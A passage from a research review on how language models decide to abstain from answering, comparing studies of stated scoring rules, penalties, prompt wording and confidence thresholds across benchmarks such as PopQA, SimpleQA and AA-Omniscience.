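The rise in J down the table mostly reflects more frequent abstention. Between 86% and 89% of the withheld guesses were wrong whether abstaining received no credit or 0.4, and whether or not errors were penalized, so GPT-5 mini chose which questions to decline about equally well each time. When the payoffs changed from +1/0 to +1/−1/+0.4, it declined about another 19% of the questions. Roughly 85% of the additional withheld guesses were wrong, compared with 55% of all its answers, which is still evidence of self-knowledge.

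The full I-CALM prompt adds five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With the payoffs held at +1/−1/+0.4, adding these principles reduced the share of questions answered from 69% to 56% and raised J from 0.38 to 0.44. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the principles raised J more than the payoffs did. Across five models and three test sets, J was highest with the full prompt in 14 of the 15 combinations.

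The researchers also compared the models' own decisions with a simpler method. They asked for an answer and a confidence level without mentioning payoffs or principles, then kept the most confident answers, as many as the model had given under I-CALM. The full I-CALM prompt did better for Gemini (J of 0.38 against 0.33) and much better for Llama (0.49 against 0.28). The simpler method did better for GPT-5 mini, with a J of 0.48 against 0.44, and 32% of the answers it kept were wrong, compared with 36% under I-CALM. Its advantage was larger on SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of factual questions (0.23 against 0.11).

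GPT-5 mini's stated confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better than its decisions did. Wang and colleagues found a related gap in the same model, which scored better when the break-even rule determined its decisions. The improvement on HLE could come from abstaining more, but the PopQA comparison rules that out because both methods kept the same number of answers.

### Why some models moved and others did not

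| Study | Models | Questions | Payoffs varied | Change in abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Six, plus two reasoning models | MedQA, MMLU, GPQA | +8/−1 to +1/−8, abstaining earns 0 | GPQA: Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6% to 22%, GPT-4o 3% to 6% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Eleven | GSM8K, MedQA, GPQA | No stated penalty to −100, abstaining earns 0 | MedQA: none. GPQA: GPT-4o 5% to 21% |
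| Wang and colleagues | Ten | GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, HLE | −0.1 to −100, abstaining earns 0 | Nearly flat |
| Zong and colleagues | Five | PopQA, TriviaQA, SimpleQA Verified | Penalty of 0 or 1, credit from 0.2 to 0.8 | PopQA: GPT-5 mini 12% to 35% |

The choice of model explains part of the variation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o received the same questions, prompt and payoffs, but only Claude responded much to the payoffs. However, GPT-5 mini was tested in two of the studies and changed its behaviour in only one, so the prompts or questions must matter too.

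The most obvious difference between the prompts is credit for abstaining. The first three studies always gave zero credit for it and used the penalty as the main incentive. Even in the fourth study, the penalty had a weaker effect on GPT-5 mini than credit for abstaining did. The instructions also differed. Mohamadi and colleagues told models to "provide an answer that maximizes the expected reward", and Wang and colleagues asked for a best answer, while Zong and colleagues described when to say "I don't know" and let the model add a guess. Moon's experiment with "I abstain" showed how much such wording can matter when the stakes stay the same.

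Asking for confidence may also have made the models answer more. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from the full I-CALM prompt, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%. With a prompt that permitted "I don't know" but mentioned neither payoffs nor confidence, it answered 29%, fewer than under any of the payoffs in the earlier table. This could help explain the flat abstention rates that Wang and colleagues found, since their prompts also asked for confidence. It can't explain the low abstention rates in the first two studies, which used single prompts with no such request.

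Those two studies had the models reason step by step before deciding. A model that has just written out reasoning that ends in option C must discard that answer to abstain. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini ran at its minimum reasoning setting, and its reply had to begin with either an answer or "I don't know".

The type of question probably matters for a similar reason. PopQA mostly tests recall, and a model may be able to detect that it has no memory of an obscure person. On a medical question with four options, it can nearly always rule out some options and argue for another, so gaps in its knowledge are harder to detect. Under the same penalty, GPT-4o never abstained on MedQA but abstained on a fifth of GPQA, so the questions clearly make some difference. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because abstention also stayed nearly flat on HLE, the hardest set. Seven of the ten models tested there were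 very overconfident, reporting an average confidence above 77% on questions they usually got wrong.

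## Scoring rules printed in benchmark questions

In those four studies, researchers added payoffs to exam questions to see how models would react. Kalai and colleagues want benchmark makers to do this routinely. In their April 2026 *Nature* article, they call a question "open rubric" if the prompt makes clear how errors and abstentions will be scored. One of their sample prompts gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and adds that the model should therefore abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. When errors carry no penalty, the prompt states that only correct answers earn credit and instructs the model to make its best guess if unsure.

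### Stated and hidden penalties

Evaluators have usually applied penalties only when scoring, after the model has answered, so the penalty doesn't affect the answers. SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024), allows this because graders mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The evaluator's choice of penalty for wrong answers can determine which model scores higher. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while model B answers 55, gets 45 of those right, and abstains on the rest. A leads 60 to 45 if there is no penalty, but B leads 35 to 20 if each wrong answer loses one point. A model told the penalty could answer like A when it is low and like B when it is high.

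In an earlier version of the article, which OpenAI released in 2025, the researchers argue that one model could be the best at every stated threshold, whereas hidden thresholds force a trade-off. They accept that no single threshold suits every use, but argue that even an arbitrary one allows objective grading if the prompt states it.

Without a numerical confidence threshold, a model has little basis for deciding when to decline. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave, only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is consistent with any threshold between 0 and 1.

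### How ten benchmarks score "I don't know"

The researchers also examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine of them, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, HLE and the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. The grading instructions assign a 3 or 4 to replies that don't help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to fair replies with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer that is partly made up.

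HLE also reports calibration error, but this doesn't measure how often a model makes things up. A model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated.

The researchers chose the ten benchmarks for their influence, and ten is a small sample. The larger collection behind one of the leaderboards includes tests that credit "I don't know", such as a test of social bias where that is the correct answer to many questions. OpenAI argues that a few additional tests of this kind are not enough while the main scoreboards still reward guessing. The researchers therefore propose adding scoring rules to existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench.

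Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests and ranks models, argues that a model should never make up facts, but that trying something that might not work can be useful when coding new features. A stated rule could reflect this by setting no penalty for errors in code that a programmer will review and a high penalty for errors in code that goes straight into use.

### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

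In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They asked each question without a scoring rule, then with one equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, corresponding to confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The prompts expressed the rule as credit for abstaining. A small test of prompts that used penalties suggested similar performance, but in Zong and colleagues' experiments credit had a much larger effect than penalties.

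As the threshold rose, the models abstained more in all cases but one. These are their scores per question at a penalty of 1:

| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Score, rule hidden | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Every score rose when the prompt included the rule. The scores were above zero without it, so abstaining more often at random would have lowered them. The models must have withheld more wrong answers than right ones, unless the rule led them to work out their answers more carefully.

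At penalties of 3 and 9, however, every model scored below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models became more cautious as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to bring their scores up to zero.

Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. But a model with accurate confidence would get the same result if it misapplied the threshold, and the researchers didn't ask the models how confident they were. Some of the small open models in Moon's experiments didn't follow stated thresholds consistently. The sample prompts also include advice about when to abstain, so a model could become more cautious without weighing the payoffs.

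### A check that lowers accuracy

The case study mainly tested which kind of scoring would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces made-up answers. The method was a consistency check in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it submits the first one. Otherwise, it abstains. A model is more likely to repeat an answer it has learned than one it has guessed.

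The table gives each result without the check, then with it:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score at a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question stated no scoring rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy because it sometimes withheld a correct answer. Grok 4's correct answers fell by 13 percentage points, but its wrong answers fell by far more, from about 47% to 15%. Accuracy counts only correct answers, so a developer who judged the check by accuracy would reject it despite the drop in wrong answers.

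With a stated scoring rule, the check helped every model at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, abstaining could not help, so the researchers changed the method and had the model pick the better of its two answers, which makes the improvement there less surprising. The check also needs more than twice as many queries as a single answer, so some improvement is expected.

A hidden penalty would also have encouraged developers to adopt the check. At a hidden penalty of 1, the check raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21 and improved the other three models' scores. The advantage of stating the rule is that developers no longer have to sacrifice accuracy to reduce errors, because the model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty.

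Two of the models scored higher with only the check than with only the stated rule. GPT-5 scored 0.28 with the check and 0.18 with the rule, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.52 and 0.46. Comparing two answers evidently exposed errors that these models did not avoid when they decided on a single answer, even with the rule in the prompt.

### Telling a cautious model to guess

Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA, in a separate run from the one behind OpenAI's earlier figures:

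| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Given only the questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini. When both models were told that only correct answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. Its accuracy had been lower without these instructions only because it abstained so often.

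The same numbers are good evidence that GPT-5-mini has some self-knowledge. When told to guess, it answered about an additional 62% of the questions, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. About 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without being told to guess. GPT-5-mini had therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, without any stated payoff.

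Claude Opus 4.5 shows a weaker version of this pattern. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, it abstained on about a third of the questions. It would have got roughly a quarter of those right, compared with 55% of the ones it answered.

### Scores that deduct points for errors in 2026

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions that Artificial Analysis built. Its main score is

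100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

with nothing added or deducted for abstentions and partly correct answers. An error costs as much as a correct answer earns, so the threshold is 0.5. The prompt reveals only part of this rule. It asks the model to be clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer", but it gives no numbers. A model can't tell from this whether to answer when it is 30% sure or only when it is 70% sure.

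Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. That would raise most scores, but it would also lower the confidence threshold for answering to 1/3, making more guesses worthwhile.

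They also report a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer when it didn't give a correct one. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so its main score was about −10.

Newer models have much lower hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, the two lowest rates among late-2026 models. But a model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate isn't evidence of self-knowledge unless the model also answers many questions correctly.

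A model can also lead on the main score while guessing often. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 had the highest main score but ranked only 15th for avoiding hallucinations. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 10. Another gets 30 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 65. The first scores 50 with a hallucination rate of 67%, and the second scores 25 with a rate of 7%.

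Artificial Analysis also counts the benchmark in its overall ranking of models. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that in version 5.0, accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the total and the non-hallucination rate another 5%. If the non-hallucination rate is 1 minus the hallucination rate, the confidence a model needs before answering depends on its other results, so an evaluator couldn't print one threshold for every model. For a model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions, answering another question raises the expected total if the chance of being right is above about 56%. With 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 abstentions, the chance must be above about 77%.

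Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, use a similar net score, correct answers minus wrong ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, takes its questions from the public part of AA-Omniscience. It explains how Anthropic scores the answers, but not whether Anthropic tells the model the scoring rule.

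Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 per question, slightly below the older Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Because the net scores were so close, about half of the extra answers must have been right. Mythos 5.1 would therefore rank above Mythos 5 on accuracy, but below it if each wrong answer lost three points.

### Penalties in human exams

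Exam boards have long used such rules for people. The 2025 version of OpenAI's article lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the Mathematical Association of America's contests, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. The instructions for these exams state the rule.

Even with a stated rule, scores depend on willingness to take risks as well as on knowledge. Suppose each question has five options, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a quarter of a point. A candidate who can rule out two options has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, and gains a sixth of a point on average by guessing. Over 30 such questions, guessing gains five points on average.

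Fleming and Dolan's betting experiment suggests that many people would give up those points. They found that people weighed losses 2.7 times as much as gains on average, and a candidate who did so would leave all 30 questions blank.

Net scores for models could have the same problem. Two models with the same knowledge and equally accurate confidence will score differently if one is more willing to guess. Stating the rule helps if the cautious model has assumed a higher penalty than the real one, but not if it weighs losses more heavily than gains.

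### Questions without a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so hiding the scoring rule from the model is closer to ordinary use. An evaluator could also set a hidden penalty to suit each question and test whether the model recognizes how serious an error would be.

They also accept that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining is too simple for real conversations, in which a model can say "I would guess". In AA-Omniscience, for example, Jackson and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it admits ignorance but then suggests two possible names, even if one of them is right.

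The results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are a good reason to test models without a stated rule as well. When told to guess, the two models performed almost identically, with about a fifth of their answers correct and nearly all the rest wrong. When they received only the question, as they would from most users, o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini.

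## Separating the effect of the wording from the effect of the stakes

Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule gives a model both permission to abstain and a confidence threshold for answering. If abstention then rises, either could be the cause. Moon separated them by asking the same questions while varying how the prompt offered abstention and how high it set the threshold. This is the most direct test so far of whether models decline because of the stakes or because the wording suggests it.

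### One extra line and a higher threshold

Moon's main experiment used 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They are checkpoints (versions saved during training) from three stages in the development of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. As a check, Moon also ran eight other open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Half of the questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, and all asked for short facts.

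At a threshold of 0.75, the prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and stated that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer. In some conditions Moon added one more line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the abstention rates on 500 questions:

| Models | "I abstain" line | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
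|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | No | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of the 12 | Yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | No | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention when the line was present (−0.8 percentage points). When the line was absent, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a model that followed the threshold would never abstain less at a higher one.

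The rule did have an effect, since abstention was much higher with any threshold than with none. The models seem to have responded to the presence of a rule but not to the number in it. This fits Zong and colleagues' finding that offering some credit for abstaining mattered much more than the amount.

A flat abstention rate near 93% could be reasonable, because the rate can hardly rise further and a model that gives itself a less than even chance on nearly every question should abstain at all three thresholds. But without the extra line, abstention had plenty of room to rise, yet it fell. Four of the eight other models also had room to rise with the line, abstaining on between 38% and 66% of questions, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points.

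Moon also rewrote the instructions while keeping the threshold at 0.75, with one exception that had no threshold at all:

| Instruction | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| The rule, after a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| The rule alone | 20% |
| The rule as a 3-point penalty, with 0 for "I don't know" | 24% |
| Reply "I don't know" if below 75%, with the points for each outcome | 35% |
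| Say "I don't know" if you do not know (no threshold) | 55% |
| The rule with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

A rational responder would treat six of these seven prompts identically, yet abstention ranged from 9% to 91%. The one prompt without a threshold produced more abstention than five of the six that had one.

The "I abstain" line both supplies a phrase for abstaining and restricts the form of the reply, and Moon's design can't fully separate the effects of the two. The line's effect probably came from the phrase, because a request for a short reply lowered abstention, while permission to say "I don't know", with no limit on the form of the reply, raised it.

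### Inconsistent decisions on single questions

Moon also tested five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 and counted the questions that a model declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one, which no fixed probability of being correct could justify. Without the extra line, the share of such questions averaged 13.5% across the 12 checkpoints and reached 40% for the final version of OLMo 3.

The three OLMo 3 checkpoints were inconsistent on 30% to 40% of questions, while no other checkpoint exceeded 9%. The others answered most questions at every threshold, so they had few chances to be inconsistent. Inconsistency was also rare with the "I abstain" line, at 0.2% to 7.6% of questions, because the models nearly always abstained.

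Random variation may explain part of OLMo 3's inconsistency. In a separate test, Moon asked the final version 100 questions five times each at a threshold of 0.75, with some randomness in how it generated text. The model made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions. The main experiment had no such randomness, but if a decision is that close, changing one number in the prompt could change it. Moon accepts that the experiment can't rule this out, and that the threshold itself may have changed the models' confidence.

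The count also depends on what qualifies as abstaining. Moon used another language model to grade the replies, which counted some evasive replies as abstentions even without an explicit abstention. At a threshold of 0.75 without the "I abstain" line, about 13% of replies abstained explicitly in their first sentence, and the grader counted another 8% as abstentions. If only explicit abstentions count, the OLMo 3 checkpoints were inconsistent on 32% to 54% of questions and the others on at most 2.3%. The choice makes little difference to the effect of the "I abstain" line, since almost all abstentions with the line were explicit.

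### Telling the model its chance of being correct

All 12 checkpoints also scored worse than if they had always abstained. Under the rule alone at a threshold of 0.75, equivalent to a penalty of 3 points, they lost between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question. But they would have got only 35% to 61% of the questions right if they had answered them all, so the losses might reflect limited knowledge as well as poor decisions about when to answer.

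Moon tested the decision on its own by telling the models how likely their answer was to be correct. The prompt showed a question, the model's own earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%". It then gave the scoring rule and asked the model to give the answer or abstain. At 80%, a model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. It should abstain at both thresholds when the probability is 40%, and answer at both when it is 95%.

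Moon measured how far the chance of giving the answer fell when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, and calculated

(average fall at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%) − (average fall at 20%, 40% and 95%).

The first average covers the probabilities at which the right decision changes, and the second covers those at which it stays the same. Subtracting the second from the first removes any general tendency to abstain more when the prompt contains a bigger number. The resulting score is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

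A model can respond to the threshold and still score low. If its chance of answering rises only gradually with the stated probability, it can score 0.22 or less even with its cut-offs in exactly the right places. Moon therefore also estimated each model's cut-off, the stated probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. For the final version of OLMo 3, the cut-off rose only from 0.55 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.68 at a threshold of 0.9, about a third of the required increase. For the final version of Tulu 3, it fell from about 0.11 to 0.05 when it should have risen.

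Some models may have discounted the probability they were given. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated figure, so the test doesn't isolate how they use a threshold. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated figure, so it more likely failed to apply the threshold. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Wu and colleagues saw a similar difference between pure gambles and exam questions.

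Two of the larger models did better with a real question. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, although on only 20 questions each. Moon had decided in advance that a score of 0.30 would count as applying the threshold. Yet when the two models answered ordinary questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 for Phi-4.

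In the probe, the model reads a probability and compares it with another number in the prompt. With an ordinary question, it first has to estimate its chance of being correct, and it may never do so unless asked. Very high confidence could also make a model insensitive to the threshold, since an answer that is 95% likely to be right is worth giving at both 0.5 and 0.9. But this doesn't explain Phi-4's behaviour. It reported at least 90% confidence in 95% of its answers, so if it had acted on its reported confidence, it would have declined about 5% of the questions at a threshold of 0.9, rather than the 41% it did decline.

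Larger models may well be better at this. In all three families where Moon compared two sizes, the larger model scored higher in the probe. OLMo 2, for example, scored 0.01 at 7 billion parameters and 0.25 at 32 billion. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested also abstained more in nearly every case as the same rule's threshold rose. Moon's flat abstention rates are therefore weak evidence about frontier models, or about tasks other than short factual questions.

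Moon also varied the threshold in only one wording of the rule, with and without the extra line, and another wording might have worked better. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80% with the prompt they had written for GPT-4o. They generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, abstention rose with the threshold. Testing a single wording is therefore not enough to show that a model can't respond to a threshold.

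### A threshold applied outside the model

If a model won't apply a threshold, an evaluator can apply one to the model's assessment of its answers. Moon used P(True), a measure that researchers at Anthropic introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model proposes an answer, then judges whether it is correct. The researchers found that this worked encouragingly well on a range of tasks, and better when the model saw several of its own attempts before judging one.

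In Moon's version, the model sees the question and its proposed answer in a new conversation and is asked whether the answer is correct, with the options "A. True" and "B. False". P(True) comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters before it writes either. Moon swapped the options and averaged the results, in case the model preferred one letter.

P(True) must be calibrated before it can be used as a probability of being correct. If answers with a P(True) of 0.95 are right only 60% of the time, a threshold of 0.75 should reject them. Moon therefore used questions with known answers to convert each P(True) value into the success rate observed at that value, and gave the model's answer only if the converted value exceeded the threshold. The table compares this external threshold with the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints.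 The gain is the score minus the score for always abstaining, where a correct answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns points equal to the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered, own decisions | Answered, external threshold | Accuracy, own | Accuracy, external | Gain, own | Gain, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.025 | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.008 | +0.012 |
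| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | +0.001 |

With the external threshold, abstention rose from 54% to 96% as the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9. The models' own abstention should have changed by about as much if they had used the same information, but with the "I abstain" line it changed by less than 1 point. The external threshold was clearly better at 0.5, but its advantage at 0.75 could be due to chance, and at 0.9 both methods scored about the same as always abstaining.

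The accuracy figures are also good evidence of self-knowledge. When Moon told the models never to abstain, they got about 47% of these questions right. With the "I abstain" line, they answered only a few, but got more than 80% of those right. The line made them abstain far too often at a threshold of 0.5, but they didn't choose at random which questions to answer. Using P(True) to select the same number of questions did not give clearly better results. Most of the external threshold's advantage at 0.5 therefore seems to come from answering more questions, not from choosing better ones.

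Without the extra line, the comparison was less clear. For every 100 abstentions, the models withheld on average about 7 more correct answers than if they had abstained on the questions with the lowest P(True). But some checkpoints withheld fewer correct answers than they would have under that rule, and the results changed with the grading method. Moon considers the comparison too fragile to support a conclusion about how the models decide.

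The external threshold worked much less well when the conversion came from different questions. Moon calculated the success rates on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the method answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored 0.066 below always abstaining, which means only about 52% of its answers were right. The models' own decisions under the "I abstain" line scored 0.071 higher than the method.

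P(True) ranked the PopQA questions in the same order whichever conversion Moon used, but the conversion from TriviaQA set the cut-off too low. It overstated how often a given P(True) went with a correct answer on PopQA, so the method answered too many questions. With the conversion from PopQA, the method was too cautious on TriviaQA but still clearly beat the models' own decisions at a threshold of 0.5. The Anthropic researchers had found a related problem in 2022, when they trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before proposing one and the predictions were poorly calibrated on new tasks.

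An external threshold also requires an extra query for every answer and questions with known answers. With the final version of OLMo 3 and a threshold of 0.75, 100 such questions weren't enough to beat always abstaining, but 200 were. Without any conversion, the same method lost 0.89 points per question on the scale that deducts 3 points for an error.

### Adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions

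Adding an answer option can have a large effect even when there are no stakes. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite logic problems that ask whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. Every problem had a definite answer, but when the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell from 79% to 60%. Adding it to four-option questions on science, medicine and other subjects made little difference.

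The name of the extra option hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the rate at which models chose that option changed by at most about 6 percentage points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra "Unknown" option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% of them right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the abstentions came from a bias rather than inability. As further evidence, they report that in 41% of the cases where a model chose "Unknown", its written reasoning had already reached the correct conclusion.

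The wording caused the models to abstain, but their information about the problems still affected which ones they declined. When they chose true or false with "Unknown" available, they were right about 91% of the time, so the problems they declined were much harder for them than the rest. Whether the extra option hurt their score depends on the penalty for an error. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, the option lowered the average score from about 59 to 54 points per 100 problems. If an error loses 3 points, it raised the score from about 18 to 42.

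"Unknown" can also mean that the premises don't settle whether the conclusion is true, and in both test sets it is the official answer to some other problems for that reason. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, their explanations cited the problem rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. These models may have made a logical mistake about the premises rather than reported doubt about themselves. They chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer, so they weren't just selecting the extra option whenever it was available.

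The effect also seems to shrink in larger models. Among Gemma 4 models trained to follow instructions, the larger ones chose "Unknown" less often on the problems with a definite answer, and the two largest chose it about as often as versions without that training.

### Changing the penalty or the instruction

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, directly compared the effects of penalty size and instruction wording. They took mathematics questions with ten options and removed the correct one, so the only good reply was "ABSTAIN". The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, with a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 points for an error. To exclude questions that a model couldn't solve anyway, they looked only at those it had answered correctly in all three earlier runs with the correct option included.

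The table shows how often three of the models chose a wrong option on these questions. In the first three columns, the penalty varies and the prompt includes an instruction to abstain if none of the options is correct. In the last two, the penalty stays at 1 and that instruction changes.

| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Told to maximize its score | Told to abstain if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
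| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 41.1% | 48.2% |

Quadrupling the penalty changed almost nothing, while the choice of instruction changed the error rate by a factor of up to about 3.6. But the penalties were a weak test of whether models respond to the stakes, because even a rational responder's error rate could have stayed flat. With 4 points for a correct answer, answering breaks even at an 11% chance of being correct when the penalty is 0.5, and at only 33% when it is 2. A model that concludes every option is wrong should therefore abstain at all three penalties, and one that gives its top option a 40% chance should answer at all three.

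The most effective instruction told the model that the list might not contain a correct option, which gave it useful information about the question as well as encouraging caution. Telling a model to abstain if it was unsure worked much less well, possibly because a model that can solve the problem isn't unsure until it fails to find its answer in the list. Since abstaining was always right, we can't tell from this experiment whether the better instruction would also make models abstain when a correct option was available.

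### Confident claims earlier in the conversation

A model's caution also depends on what the user, or the model itself, has already claimed. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied models that answer difficult questions by searching for information. In one part of the study, they turned off the search tools and supplied the text themselves. They first collected wrong answers each model gave without any documents. They then asked the same questions again with on-topic passages that contained neither the correct answer nor the wrong one, and added the wrong answer to the conversation in different ways.

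In one version, the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. Compared with giving the same passages without the claim, this raised abstention by 41 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 21 points for Qwen3.5-35B. It had almost no effect on Gemma 4 31B or Nemotron 3 Nano. In another version, the wrong answer appeared as a confident statement the model had made earlier. This lowered Gemma's abstention by 32 points. Gemma gave the wrong answer on 160 of the 383 questions on which it had abstained without the statement.

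The passages were identical in each comparison, so the models had no new evidence about the correct answer. The user's claim also caused some unnecessary abstention when the passages contained the answer. In those cases, gpt-oss was right 95% of the time without the claim and 82% with it, and its abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 8.3%.

A model may abstain more often after such a claim because it can't confirm the claim, rather than because it gave in to pressure. The user asked for confirmation, and a model that found no support might reasonably reply that it could not determine the answer, which Pagadala and colleagues counted as abstaining. They changed the speaker, the degree of confidence and the request together, so they can't tell which change mattered. None of these prompts offered a reward or a penalty, but the results show that an evaluator who tests a payoff mid-conversation needs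 to keep the earlier messages the same.

### What evaluators should report

Moon concludes that a high abstention rate is not evidence that a model is following a stated threshold, and asks evaluators to report three quantities together:

- How often the model abstains.
- Whether its decisions respond consistently to the stated threshold.
- Which questions it answers, compared with the ones that a separate measure of its confidence would select if it answered the same number.

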